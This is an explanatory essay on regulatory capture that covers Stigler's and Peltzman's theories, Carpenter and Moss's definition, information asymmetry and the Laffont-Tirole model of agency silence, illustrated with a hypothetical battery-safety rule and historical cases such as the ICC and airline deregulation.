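# Regulatory capture and the limits of rules enforced from outside a powerful organisation

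## How rules from outside are meant to work, and what capture means

Governments restrain powerful private organisations mostly by writing rules and enforcing them. Regulatory capture is industry influence that turns such a rule, or its enforcement, away from the public interest and toward the industry's. The term dates from the middle of the twentieth century, but Americans were already complaining about undue corporate influence on their government in the nineteenth, as Philip Wallach recounts in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. Rules from outside can also fail in other ways. An organisation can follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, prepare specially for tests, or pay the fine and carry on.

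A legislature passes a law that sets an aim, and a regulator works out the detail. A regulator is a public body that applies and enforces rules on firms it does not own or run. The regulated organisation has to comply, and the public is supposed to benefit. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, the legal scholar Richard Posner (1974) explained why legislatures delegate the detail by comparing a legislature to a firm whose costs rise steeply with its output, because every law takes bargaining among many members. As business piles up, legislators delegate more of it and supervise each regulator less. Posner inferred a "life cycle" in which a regulator starts work while legislators care about the problem, and then their attention moves elsewhere.

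### One rule in four stages

In an invented case, home batteries that store solar power have caused fires, and a legislature passes an act requiring manufacturers to keep the fire risk "acceptably low". The legislature gives a regulator the job of enforcing the act.

The regulator first has to write the rule, which means turning "acceptably low" into something a laboratory can check. It proposes a test: when one cell in a battery pack overheats, the fire must not spread to the next. To choose that test well, officials need to know how often cells overheat, which designs stop the spread, and what those designs cost, but the manufacturers hold the failure records and the cost figures. A manufacturer can hand over only the records that suit it, overstate the cost, or propose a test that its own product already passes and a smaller rival's does not. It can also bypass the regulator and ask the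 legislature to narrow the act.

Then somebody has to decide what the words cover, such as whether a battery in a detached garage counts as one in a home, or whether a software update that speeds up charging creates a new product that needs a new test. People argue over definitions when the text fixes the requirement in advance (a rule, in the lawyers' narrower sense), and over what was reasonable when it leaves the requirement to be judged afterwards (a standard). In both cases officials need to know how people use the product. The manufacturer can ask for a favourable interpretation, sue over an unfavourable one, or design its next model to fall just outside the definition.

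At inspection, the regulator needs to know whether the packs leaving the factory match the pack that passed. Its inspectors see only a few packs on a few days, while the manufacturer sees them all and may be able to pick the sample, tidy up before a visit, or leave a bad result in a file that no inspector thinks to request. The manufacturer may also offer to do some of the testing itself, and a regulator short of staff may well accept.

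The last step is the penalty. Officials must prove that the packs failed and sometimes that managers knew. To set a fine large enough to change behaviour, they also need to know how much the manufacturer saved by breaking the rules. The manufacturer can dispute the facts, appeal, settle, or treat the fine as a running cost.

The rule works only if every stage works, so the manufacturer does not have to weaken all of them. A strict test protects nobody if inspectors never visit, and a thorough inspection achieves little if the fine is smaller than what the manufacturer saves by breaking the rule.

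### What the regulator does not know

At every stage the manufacturer knows more than the regulator about its own costs, products and risks. Economists call this information asymmetry. Suppose that the safer battery design adds 30 dollars to the cost of a pack and prevents 60 dollars of fire damage, so the rule is worth having. If the manufacturers put the cost at 90 dollars and the officials have no other source, even officials trying to serve the public will drop the rule. They can't solve this by dividing every industry figure by three, because sooner or later a firm that reports 90 will be telling the truth, and the officials will then impose a rule that costs more than it saves.

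The same difficulty is easiest to see where the regulator sets a price. Conversable Economist's *The Nobel Prize to Jean Tirole* (2014) describes the usual pattern under a price cap. The firm persuades the regulator that its costs are high, wins a high cap, cuts its costs, and makes large profits for a few years before claiming high costs again at the next review. The extra profit is a rent, meaning profit above what the firm would need to stay in business, and here it comes from what the firm knows about its costs and the regulator doesn't. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Tirole, an economist who won the prize for work on market power and regulation, credits him and Jean-Jacques Laffont with a partial remedy in 1986. The regulator offers several contracts and lets the firm choose among them. A firm with low costs does best under a fixed price, while a firm with high costs prefers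 to have its expenses covered, so the regulator learns something about the firm from its choice. The remedy is partial because the regulator has to leave a low-cost firm some of the rent to get it to reveal itself.

Safety regulators also struggle to get information from firms, which have little reason to volunteer facts that will lead to costly rules. In *Seeking Truth for Power*, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) add that other firms can be expected to punish a firm that does, and that the firm cannot take the information back once it has shared it. The regulator can then use it against the entire sector.

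### Breaking a rule, avoiding it and changing it

A battery manufacturer breaks the rule if it ships packs under a false certificate, knowing they would fail the test. It avoids the rule lawfully if it relabels the same packs as industrial equipment, which the act does not cover. Banks have done something similar by choosing the legal form that put them under the least demanding regulator, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. If the manufacturer persuades the regulator to accept a weaker test, it changes the rule and can then comply with it fully.

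The difference matters because penalties apply only to the manufacturer with the false certificate. To stop relabelling, the regulator needs a better definition. When a firm has changed the rule, there may be nothing to correct, because lobbying is legal and sometimes the firm is right that the test was a bad one. Anyone alleging capture has to show that the industry brought about the change and that it was a change for the worse, not just that the industry liked it.

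### What counts as capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) try to make that separation strict. Under their definition, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately turns a law, or the way officials apply that law, away from the public interest and toward its own. This must happen consistently or repeatedly, so a single favour does not count. Capture can make rules stricter or weaker. The early theorists worried about strict rules that keep rivals out of the market, such as a battery test that only the largest manufacturer can pass. A test so weak that everyone passes could also be the result of capture. Carpenter and Moss call this second pattern corrosive capture and think it has become the more common complaint.

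Their test has three parts. Anyone who alleges capture must state what the public interest required, clearly enough that others could disprove it. They must show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry acted deliberately to get that result, and that its actions were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

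Each requirement is hard to meet. People disagree about the public interest, and Carpenter and Moss decline to choose between measuring it by what democratic majorities repeatedly support and by economic costs and benefits. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, using the intent of the statutes that Congress passes. That baseline is easier to apply, but it doesn't reveal cases where an industry got its way while Congress was drafting the statute. Causation is also hard to establish. Cary Coglianese observes in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that influence, unlike lobbying, can't be seen, because finding it requires estimating what the regulator would have done had no one lobbied it.

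A benefit to industry does not prove capture, because every rule shifts money from someone to someone else and so has winners. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, then the American broadcasting regulator, refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers attributed the decision to established stations that wanted to keep competitors out. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the historical record. According to Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they found no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters, and they found that every major interest group had supported the decision, including listeners and the makers of radio sets.

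A regulator's failure does not establish capture either. Officials can be lazy, short-sighted or incompetent, as Coglianese notes, and their mistakes will sometimes favour industry. They may also be doing what elected politicians want. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States, became a standard example of capture after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. That reputation had some basis, since investigators had documented bribery and lavish gifts. Yet Christopher Carrigan, whose study Wallach reviews, found that the agency's eagerness to open the Gulf of Mexico to drilling followed a broad public consensus in favour of more energy production. The bribery was wrong, but on Carrigan's evidence the policy would probably have been much the same without it.

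Contact between officials and firms is even weaker evidence of capture. A regulator that never spoke to battery manufacturers would know very little about batteries. Coglianese and colleagues argue that informal dealings can work in the government's favour, because a firm will say things in private that its competitors would punish it for saying in public. They accept that the same privacy can hide abuse.

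Carpenter and Moss concede that their insistence on intent may lead them to miss real cases. Their closest American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now-abolished regulator that decided which airlines could fly which routes, and even there they call the proof of industry action "elusive". Wallach sees this as a sign of a deeper problem. In political argument, he writes, a charge of capture spares the accuser from showing why a policy is bad, because anyone who defends the policy can be dismissed as a tool of special interests. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, drew on 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to argue that those who lose a regulatory fight are more likely than those who win it to call the process captured. Complaints of capture will therefore overstate how common it is, while the strict test will understate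 it.

### Strong and weak capture

Capture also comes in degrees, and the degree decides what to do about it. Under strong capture the public would be better off with no rule at all, or with a completely new one. Under weak capture, industry influence has made the rule worse than it should be, but the rule still does more good than harm. Moss and Carpenter put this as a sum. Let B be the benefits of a rule, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that would make the rule worth having. Capture is strong when

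B − K − C < η

and weak when C is too small to push the total below that line.

In the battery example, B is 60 dollars a pack and K is 30. With η at zero, the public can lose up to 30 dollars a pack to capture before it would be better off without the rule. If the industry wins an exemption for older models and the extra fires cost 10 dollars a pack, the rule still has a net benefit of 20 dollars. This is weak capture, and the sensible response is to remove the exemption. If the largest manufacturer instead secures a test that drives its cheaper rivals out of business, and this costs the public 40 dollars a pack, the rule does a net harm of 10 dollars.

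By this calculation, capture can be weak even when an industry has bent a very valuable rule a long way, and strong when it has only slightly bent a rule that was barely worth having. Carpenter later used "strong capture" differently in ProMarket, to mean that industry in effect writes and carries out the policy. Capture can be strong in this later sense but weak by the earlier calculation, because a rule that an industry drafted for itself may still leave the public better off than no rule.

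Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from no more than weak capture, and that strong capture is rare. Their case studies, which are mostly American, tend to support this. But some of the rarity must come from the definition, which counts a case as captured only if someone has proved intent.

### The public-interest view

The older account of regulation, the public-interest theory, holds that governments regulate because the public demands a remedy for something that markets do badly. It gives capture no special role. The battery rule fits the theory well, because buyers cannot judge the fire risk and a fire may spread to neighbours who never bought a battery. Posner found two assumptions behind the theory, that markets left alone are fragile and that government regulation costs almost nothing. He argued that if the theory were right, regulation would cluster in industries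 with monopolies or large harms to outsiders. By 1974 some fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. Governments were fixing prices and restricting entry in trucking, taxis and airlines, where few economists could see the need.

Defenders could blame the bad results on poor management of sound aims, but Posner answered that influential groups had often wanted those results. American railroads, for instance, supported the original law against price discrimination because discrimination was undermining their cartels. He admitted that this was not decisive, since other groups had backed the same laws. His more damaging objection was that the theory has no mechanism. Economists can explain how self-interested trades move resources to where people value them, but nobody had explained how a shared sense of the public good becomes a statute. Posner may have been attacking a position that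 few had held in so simple a form. Hantke-Domas, in *The public interest theory of regulation*, raises the possibility that no such theory ever existed.

People who have written rules offer a better defence. In ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation at the White House from 2009 to 2012, disputes the economist George Stigler's claim that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Sunstein lists rules that fit the claim badly. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, at a projected cost of more than $600 million a year and despite strenuous opposition from car companies. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency limited greenhouse gases from power plants over the objections of electricity providers. Sunstein says officials issued such rules because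 they believed the benefits exceeded the costs. This is a former official's account of decisions he had a hand in, and an industry that fails to stop a rule may still win concessions in its details. But the examples do show that industry doesn't always get what it wants.

Richard Epstein, a legal scholar writing in the same ProMarket collection, thinks the public-interest theory still explains regulation less well than Stigler's, but that industry loses far more often than Stigler supposed. He thinks much depends on how many people are watching. When an issue is notorious, popular pressure can overwhelm even a well-organised industry, and a large new body of rules follows. Once public attention moves on, the industry can whittle the rules away through small amendments that hardly anyone else reads.

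## Why industries often win control of the rules made for them

In 1892 Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, was considering a campaign to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Congress had created the commission five years earlier, largely in response to western farmers who believed that the railroads were abusing their power over freight rates. Perkins's lawyer, Richard Olney, who became US Attorney General a few months later, advised him against the campaign. Olney wrote that it would probably fail, and that if the railroads called the commission useless, Congress might give it the powers it lacked. The courts had limited the ICC so much that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", yet it satisfied the public demand that somebody supervise the railroads. Olney expected the commissioners to take the railroads' view more and more as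 the agency grew older, until it became "a sort of barrier between the business corporations and the people".

Olney's forecast was only partly right. Congress gave the ICC power to set maximum railroad rates in 1906 and strengthened it again in 1910, so the commission did not simply become more compliant with age. But by the middle of the twentieth century, political scientists described an agency much like the one he had predicted. Huntington (1952) named *The Marasmus of the ICC* after a wasting disease. Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, devoted a chapter to the "life cycle" of such agencies. In that cycle, political support for the regulator fades, as in Posner's later account, and it ends up protecting the industry that Congress told it to control.

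An agency's age does not explain much by itself, because something has to reduce the public's interest in the agency without reducing the industry's. Some historians also doubt that there was any decline to explain. Gabriel Kolko argued, as Posner did, that railroads had wanted federal regulation from the start to protect their cartels. William Novak, whose chapter Wallach reviews, disputes the idea that the people who designed the early commissions overlooked the danger of corporate influence. He says they argued about it constantly. Age plays no part in Weingast's (1978) model. Producers dominate an agency when the wider public stops rewarding politicians for their work on the issue, and a captured agency can recover if the public starts rewarding them again.

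### What an industry can want from the state

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler tried to explain regulation in terms of supply and demand. The article is the source of the thesis that Sunstein disputes, that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Stigler began with what the state supplies, which is the power to compel people to pay taxes and follow rules. No private firm has this power, but an industry can use the state's power in four ways.

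An industry can ask the state for money. American airlines had collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies by 1968, which they could receive even if they carried no mail. An industry can also ask the state to keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its product, or promote goods that people buy alongside it. In Stigler's example, butter producers would like to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Finally, an industry can ask the state to fix prices. Firms may want this even when new rivals are kept out, because they still compete with one another. A trucking company that already has a licence can add trucks, so limiting the number of licences will not keep freight rates high unless someone also controls the rates.

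Stigler asked why powerful industries so rarely settle for cash, which looks like the simplest favour a government can give. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which raised the cost of petroleum by at least $5 billion a year. He put the quota's value to refiners at only $2.5 billion, so paying them that amount directly would have cost the public half as much. But a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share the money. If the government gives $100 million a year to an industry of five firms, each gets $20 million. Once five more firms have set up to collect it, each gets $10 million, and more will follow as long as there is anything left to collect. A rule that keeps new firms out preserves the gains for the firms that lobbied for it. Stigler thought that industries that cannot easily expand might be content with cash.

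The official reason for the oil quota was national defence. Stigler replied that a tariff would have protected domestic producers just as well, and the Treasury would have kept the proceeds.

### Five firms and 50 million consumers

It is still odd that a democracy would agree to any of this, since the losers nearly always outnumber the winners. A hypothetical example shows how it can happen.

Suppose five firms make a product for $10 a unit, and competition keeps the price at $10. At that price, 50 million consumers buy 20 million units a year. The firms ask for a rule that would keep out new rivals and let them charge $20. As the price rose, sales would fall steadily to 10 million units. The firms would then profit by $100 million a year, or $20 million each. Consumers would pay an extra $100 million for the units they still bought and lose another $50 million in benefits from the units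 they gave up, for a total loss of $150 million a year, or $3 each.

The rule costs consumers $50 million more than it earns the firms. It would lose badly in a referendum, but there won't be one, so the outcome depends a lot on who argues for or against it.

If either side could win with a $10 million campaign, the five firms could pay $2 million each to gain $20 million each. They can all meet in one room and would notice if one of them didn't pay. Even if four refused, the fifth could cover the whole bill and still come out $10 million ahead. The consumers could raise the same sum with 20 cents each, and each would be $2.80 better off. But a consumer who doesn't pay gets the same protection if the others do, and one person's 20 cents achieves nothing if they don't. Collecting 20 cents from each of 50 million people would also probably cost more than it raised. Most consumers would never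 even learn that the rule exists, because finding out takes more than $3 worth of anyone's time.

The economist Mancur Olson had worked out this logic in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who benefit from a group's efforts whether or not they contribute have a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake can overcome this problem more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake, even when the large group stands to lose more in total. Stigler mentioned Olson only in a footnote and admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. But Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later his colleague, writes in ProMarket that Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that producers would organise better than consumers. Drawing on the political economist Anthony Downs, Peltzman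 adds that consumers are "rationally ignorant" because each has too little at stake to justify learning about the rule.

Elections do little to help consumers. When people buy train tickets, they decide one trip at a time whether to spend their own money on trains, and those who never travel have no say. In an election everyone has a say, but only every few years and on all issues at once. A politician who turns down ten large industries can therefore expect all ten to work to elect a more obliging successor. Stigler doubted that anyone could hold office with the support of everyone mildly opposed to oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards, because few of them would vote on those issues.

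An industry offers politicians votes and resources in return for favours. The resources include campaign contributions, help with fundraising and jobs for party workers. Stigler also guessed that there are many lawyers in politics partly because a company can reward a legislator by sending business to his law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a legislator who was a doctor. According to The New York Review of Books, dairy cooperatives gave $422,500 to President Nixon's campaign in 1971. Two days after a White House meeting with dairy farmers, the Department of Agriculture raised the support price of milk, which added at least $500 million to farmers' income, or more than $1,000 for each dollar contributed. The contributions may not fully explain the decision, though, because dairy farmers also had votes in many districts.

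Industries do not get these favours in the form that would make them the most money. Small firms have votes too, and they tend to get a larger share of the benefits than their size would justify. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8 percent. Official procedure is slow and costly. Outsiders also get a hearing, which made it hard for railroads to close unprofitable lines. Stigler expected an industry to weigh all this before deciding whether regulation was worth having.

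### Trucks, banks and barbers

Some of Stigler's evidence concerned the entry of new firms into regulated industries. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking and bus companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, although the amount of freight they carried grew enormously. By the late 1960s, regulators were receiving more than 5,000 applications for new certificates each year.

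Stigler also cited an estimate that federal deposit insurance, which new banks needed before they could open, had cut the rate of entry into banking by 60 percent. He had earlier resisted such findings. In an essay quoted by Conversable Economist, Peltzman recalls writing his doctoral dissertation on the same question while Stigler still believed that regulation had little effect. When Peltzman found a substantial fall in entry, Stigler told him to come back in six months with "the right answer", but relented when Peltzman could not find one in the data.

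The most careful test in the 1971 article concerned trucks. In the early 1930s every American state limited their weight, and trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Stigler expected the limits to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, because farmers had political influence. He also expected looser limits where the average rail journey was long, because trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances. Good roads should have the same effect, since heavy trucks would do them less damage. For four-wheel trucks in 48 states he estimated

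W = 12.28 + 0.0336F + 0.0287H + 0.2641R

where W is the weight limit in thousands of pounds, F the number of farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, H the average length of a rail haul in miles, and R the percentage of state highways with a high-quality surface. An extra 100 farm trucks per 1,000 workers went with a limit about 3,400 pounds higher, and an extra 100 miles of rail haul with one about 2,900 pounds higher. Together the three variables accounted for half of the variation between states.

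The results for six-wheel trucks were weaker. The same variables accounted for only a quarter of the variation across 46 states, and road quality was not statistically significant, although Stigler wrote that all three variables were significant.

Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on work by Carpenter, point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the pattern also has an innocent explanation. Freight travels further in thinly populated states, and a heavy truck there endangers fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set much the same limits. Safety is a less plausible explanation for a rule in Texas and Louisiana that limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railroad stations but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A truck does the same damage to a road in either case, but it competes with the railroad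 only if it runs between stations.

Stigler's other test was on occupational licensing, which makes it a crime to work as, say, a barber without a licence. He looked at when states first licensed 11 occupations, expecting the earliest laws where an occupation was large and concentrated in cities, and so better able to organise. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, though all nine were in the direction he expected, and he called the results "not robust". Again, a public-interest explanation also fits, because customers may need more protection where more people offer a service. Any licence, including those that some people have proposed for AI developers, may protect the public, keep out competitors, or do both.

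### Why no group wins everything

In Stigler's account, the industry offers more for favourable rules than anyone else and gets them. Peltzman gave a more general version of this theory in 1976. In his model, as Carrigan and Coglianese summarise it, a regulator faces demands from consumers as well as industry and looks for the outcome that wins the most political support. That outcome is almost never exactly what the industry wants.

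The five firms can show why. Suppose that the regulator can choose any price, and that because the firms are so much better organised, a dollar of profit wins three times as much support as a dollar of consumer losses costs. If π is the industry's profit, L is the consumers' loss, and w is the extra weight of the industry, the regulator chooses the price that maximises

S = wπ − L

With w at 3, the figures (in millions of dollars, apart from the price) are as follows.

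| Price | Industry profit | Consumer loss | Political support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $16 | 84 | 102 | 150 |
| $18 | 96 | 128 | 160 |
| $20 | 100 | 150 | 150 |

The regulator does best at $18. The firms would prefer $20, but raising the price by the last $2 adds only $4 million to their profit, because they lose so many sales, and it costs consumers $22 million. Even with triple weight, the firms' gain counts as only $12 million, which is less than consumers lose. Giving the firms more weight moves the price closer to $20, but never all the way. The weights are invented, but the reasoning is general. Near the price that suits an industry best, a small price cut barely reduces the firms' profit, while consumers save the full amount of the cut on each unit they buy.

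This correction matters because it means consumers can get something from a regulator that mostly serves industry. But the firms still keep $96 million of a possible $100 million, so a regulator can compromise and still leave the industry with nearly everything.

Peltzman's version also allows groups other than industry to win. In ProMarket, Richard Epstein gives the example of rent control. All the tenants live and can vote in the city, while many landlords live elsewhere. Tenants can therefore win even though they are numerous and each has far less at stake than a large landlord, which on a simple reading of Olson should favour the landlords. In 2019 New York City's rent controls became the strictest yet, despite opposition from the property industry.

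### Bootleggers and Baptists

Politicians also need to justify a rule in public, and raising their donors' profits is not a good reason to give. The economist Bruce Yandle described the usual solution in 1983 with an example from the American South. Baptists campaigned openly for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, quietly supported the same laws because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a moral argument for the laws that the bootleggers could not have made themselves.

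In Yandle's theory, this kind of alliance leads to more regulation because two groups are asking for the same rule, even if they dislike each other or have never met. Both also have a reason to check that officials enforce it, which saves the politicians some work.

Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations, applies the idea in ProMarket to car manufacturers. In 2009 the manufacturers joined President Obama at the White House to endorse tighter fuel-economy standards. Environmentalists wanted cleaner cars, and Dudley suggests that the manufacturers wanted to head off foreign competitors and a patchwork of state rules.

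An industry may also join a campaign in order to end it. In the 1960s journalists and reformers, including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, repeatedly condemned the filthy conditions in American meat plants. According to The New York Review of Books, the head of the American Meat Institute worried that people would eat less meat, and persuaded the two largest meatpackers to accept a compromise bill. President Johnson signed it in 1967, and the press lost interest. The Department of Agriculture then declined to make state inspectors meet federal standards or to replace them. The reformers had given up the publicity that was their only source of influence, while the industry kept its friends in Congress and at the department.

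Neither the support of "bootleggers", who profit from a rule, nor that of "Baptists", who sincerely back it on moral grounds, settles whether the rule is good. For example, companies that already fit a safety device may want the law to make their cheaper rivals fit it too, but Cass Sunstein points out in ProMarket that such a law could still do more good than harm.

### Industries that lost

Many American industries lost their regulation within a decade of Stigler's article. If incumbents acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, they should have been able to keep it.

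The airlines were the clearest case, because Stigler had used them as evidence. According to a book by Nader's group, discussed in The New York Review of Books, fares under the Civil Aeronautics Board were often 30 to 80 percent above competitive levels. Airlines that flew within a single state, outside the board's control, charged much less per mile. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the subject, and President Carter backed deregulation. According to Cato Institute's *Alfred Kahn, 1917–2010*, Kahn, an economist who chaired the board, played a key role in ending its controls. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978 and later abolished the board. Peltzman, in the essay quoted by Conversable Economist, says transportation deregulation went ahead "amidst significant industry resistance".

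Peltzman had watched an earlier attempt at deregulation fail. In 1970 and 1971 he served on a White House committee that was considering more competition in trucking and on the railroads. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, summoned the committee's members and told them to drop the plan, which then died. Nearly every district had some truckers and a branch of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, and their lobbying had frightened his colleagues. This was almost exactly what Stigler's theory described. In 1975, as president, Ford told his economic advisers to make transport deregulation their highest priority. Within five years Congress had enacted everything on the old committee's list.

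The truckers had not become any harder to organise in the meantime. Peltzman argues in ProMarket that the existing system had become too expensive to keep. Inflation was rising, so politicians wanted a large industry in which they could point to falling prices. The government had also taken over the bankrupt Penn Central railroad, whose losses were costing Congress billions. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the event, and Stigler's article would not have helped anyone predict the date. Peltzman also reports that neither railroads nor shippers lobbied actively for the 1971 reforms, which is awkward for the theory because both groups stood to gain and were well able to organise.

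The environmental and consumer laws of the same period pose a different problem for Olson's logic. The benefits of cleaner air are spread thinly over millions of people, while the costs fall on a few companies that know exactly what they will pay. By that logic, the companies should have won, but Congress passed the laws despite their opposition. Drug companies had already lost similar fights. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 made it harder for new competitors to enter the market, so established companies stood to gain most from them, but Daniel Carpenter notes in ProMarket that these companies fought both laws "tooth and nail".

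Conversable Economist suggests that capture may be more likely when a government sets prices and decides who can enter a market, as it did in most of the industries Stigler knew, than when it makes health and safety rules. Even safety rules can favour large firms, which can more easily pay for drug trials or comply with complicated banking rules. Peltzman says that many small American banks closed after the 2010 banking reforms for this reason. An industry may therefore lose a fight against a law and later find that the law protects it from competition.

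### How much of the theory survives

Most critics think Stigler claimed too much, since there are many counterexamples to his "as a rule". Carrigan and Coglianese partly defend him, because he also wrote that large industries do not always get what they want, and he never offered evidence that capture was the normal outcome. They also fault him for treating legislators and regulators as if they were the same people with the same incentives. Later economists built models in which a firm, an agency and Congress each have their own interests.

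Carpenter has a more basic objection to how Stigler inferred motives from results. In 1975 Stigler wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". On this view, if a rule benefits large, established companies, somebody designed it to. Carpenter showed in a mathematical paper in 2004 that this does not follow. Suppose a neutral regulator approves new drugs and updates its beliefs as evidence comes in. It will have more evidence about companies that have submitted many drugs before, so it will be less uncertain about them and may approve their products sooner. Newcomers will face longer delays, which will look like favouritism even though nobody has asked for a favour. Carpenter and his colleagues later found that this model matched the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration much better than Stigler's did. The same objection applies to Stigler's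 argument about truck weights.

Peltzman defends about half of the original claim. In ProMarket, he separates the creation of a regulator from what it does afterwards. Industries often, "perhaps mainly", resist new regulation, as they did with the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labour laws of the 1930s and the safety and environmental laws of the 1970s. Once a regulator exists, the industry has to live with it, learns how to deal with it, and usually gains a prominent part in its decisions. Other groups can have a say too, but only if they organise and apply political pressure. Peltzman concedes that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins and ends.

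This version is much easier to reconcile with the history than Stigler's. It fits both the meatpackers and Olney's railroads, which had to accept the ICC and then set about using it. It is also harder to disprove, since an industry can have a "prominent" part in decisions that mostly go against it.

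## Why a regulator may stay silent, and the evidence on jobs in industry

Stigler did not separate legislators from regulators, but the difference matters because even a legislature that wanted only to serve the public would have to learn much of what it knows about an industry from a regulator, which may have reasons to keep quiet. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, worked out when such a regulator will tell the truth and what the public must give up to ensure that it does.

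### The price of silence

Their model has a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The agency investigates and either learns the truth or learns nothing. Congress decides how much to pay the firm, but relies on the agency's report because it has no time to investigate. If the agency finds proof of the firm's costs, it can hand it over or pretend to have found nothing. It cannot forge proof, so the only thing the firm can pay it to do is stay silent about what it found.

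Suppose Congress pays a firm to run an essential service that costs either $90 million or $100 million a year. Without proof that the cost is low, Congress has to pay $100 million, because a high-cost firm would refuse to run the service for less. A low-cost firm then keeps $10 million as a rent. If the agency proves that the cost is low, Congress pays $90 million and the rent disappears. A high-cost firm earns no rent in either case, so it does not care what the agency reports.

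Let Φ be the rent that a low-cost firm would lose, s₁ the agency's income if it reveals the low costs, and s₀ its income if it reports nothing. An agency that stays silent gives up s₁ − s₀, so the firm has to offer a favour worth at least that much. Favours usually cost more than they are worth to the person who gets them. An official might value a $200 dinner at only $100, and a cash bribe could put both sides in prison. Laffont and Tirole represent this friction by λ, so that a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars. Silence therefore costs the firm (1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀), and the agency will report honestly if this is at least as much as the firm stands to lose:

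(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ

With Φ at $10 million and λ at 1, Congress has to offer the agency a reward of $5 million for revealing the truth. If the firm finds a more convenient way to do favours and λ falls to 0.25, the reward has to rise to $8 million. A ban on gifts raises λ, which reduces the reward Congress has to offer.

Few legislatures would pay officials millions of dollars for doing their jobs. Laffont and Tirole set no limit on the reward, but suppose that Congress will pay at most $1 million. With λ at 1, the firm can afford to buy silence whenever it has more than $2 million at stake. To prevent this without raising the reward, Congress has to cut the firm's stake from $10 million to $2 million.

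It could do this by paying the firm's actual costs plus 20 percent of the amount by which they fall below $100 million. A low-cost firm would then gain only $2 million from the agency's silence, but it would also have less reason to cut costs. Suppose its managers could save another $1 million by changing suppliers, which would take time and trouble they value at $300,000. Under a fixed payment, they would make the change because they would keep the whole $1 million. Under the new contract, they would not make it because they would keep only $200,000, and a net saving of $700,000 would be lost.

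Laffont and Tirole's main result is that Congress should defend itself in roughly this way, by shrinking what the firm has at stake and accepting some inefficiency. In their model Congress does so even without a cap, because rewards are paid from taxes and a smaller stake needs a smaller reward. Congress is more selective in the full model than in the example. It offers a choice of contracts and, only when the agency has reported nothing, weakens the one meant for high-cost firms, since that is the one a low-cost firm would pretend to need.

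Nobody pays bribes in this solution, because Congress has made them not worth paying. An investigator would find no corruption, yet the public would still be paying for the threat of it through the agency's reward and through contracts that give firms little reason to cut costs. The low-cost firm also loses, because it would have earned a larger rent if it had been unable to influence the agency.

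The model also adds to Olson's and Stigler's account of which groups have influence by showing that a group has more power if it gains from keeping Congress ignorant, because the agency can offer only silence. Suppose the firm pollutes. When Congress does not know the firm's costs, it uses the weaker contract, so a high-cost firm economises less, charges more and produces less. Neighbours who dislike the pollution gain from the lower output, so they want the agency to stay silent, as a low-cost firm does. Customers who want more output gain if Congress learns the truth, so they have no reason to offer the agency anything and have no influence.

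In the model, the low-cost firm's rent grows as the neighbours organise better, but only if the service is essential. If Congress can do without a high-cost firm, it may refuse to pay for high costs, and a low-cost firm then gains nothing by pretending to have them.

Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for everyone, which they admit is an oversimplification. That assumption does not fit the members whom the truckers' union frightened in 1971. The model is most useful for showing that good intentions at the top do not prevent capture lower down, and that preventing it requires giving something up.

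### A job as the favour

Cash bribes are uncommon in American regulation. Laffont and Tirole list several other favours, including friendship, an absence of public criticism from the firm, and campaign contributions to politicians with influence over the agency. Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook without receiving any favour, which is called cultural capture. Researchers have studied jobs in industry more than any other favour.

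People often move between a regulator and the firms it regulates, and some now move between governments and AI developers. Critics call this the revolving door. J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defence whom Laffont and Tirole quote, said that military officers who managed contracts might damage their chances of a second career with a contractor if they controlled the contractors too firmly.

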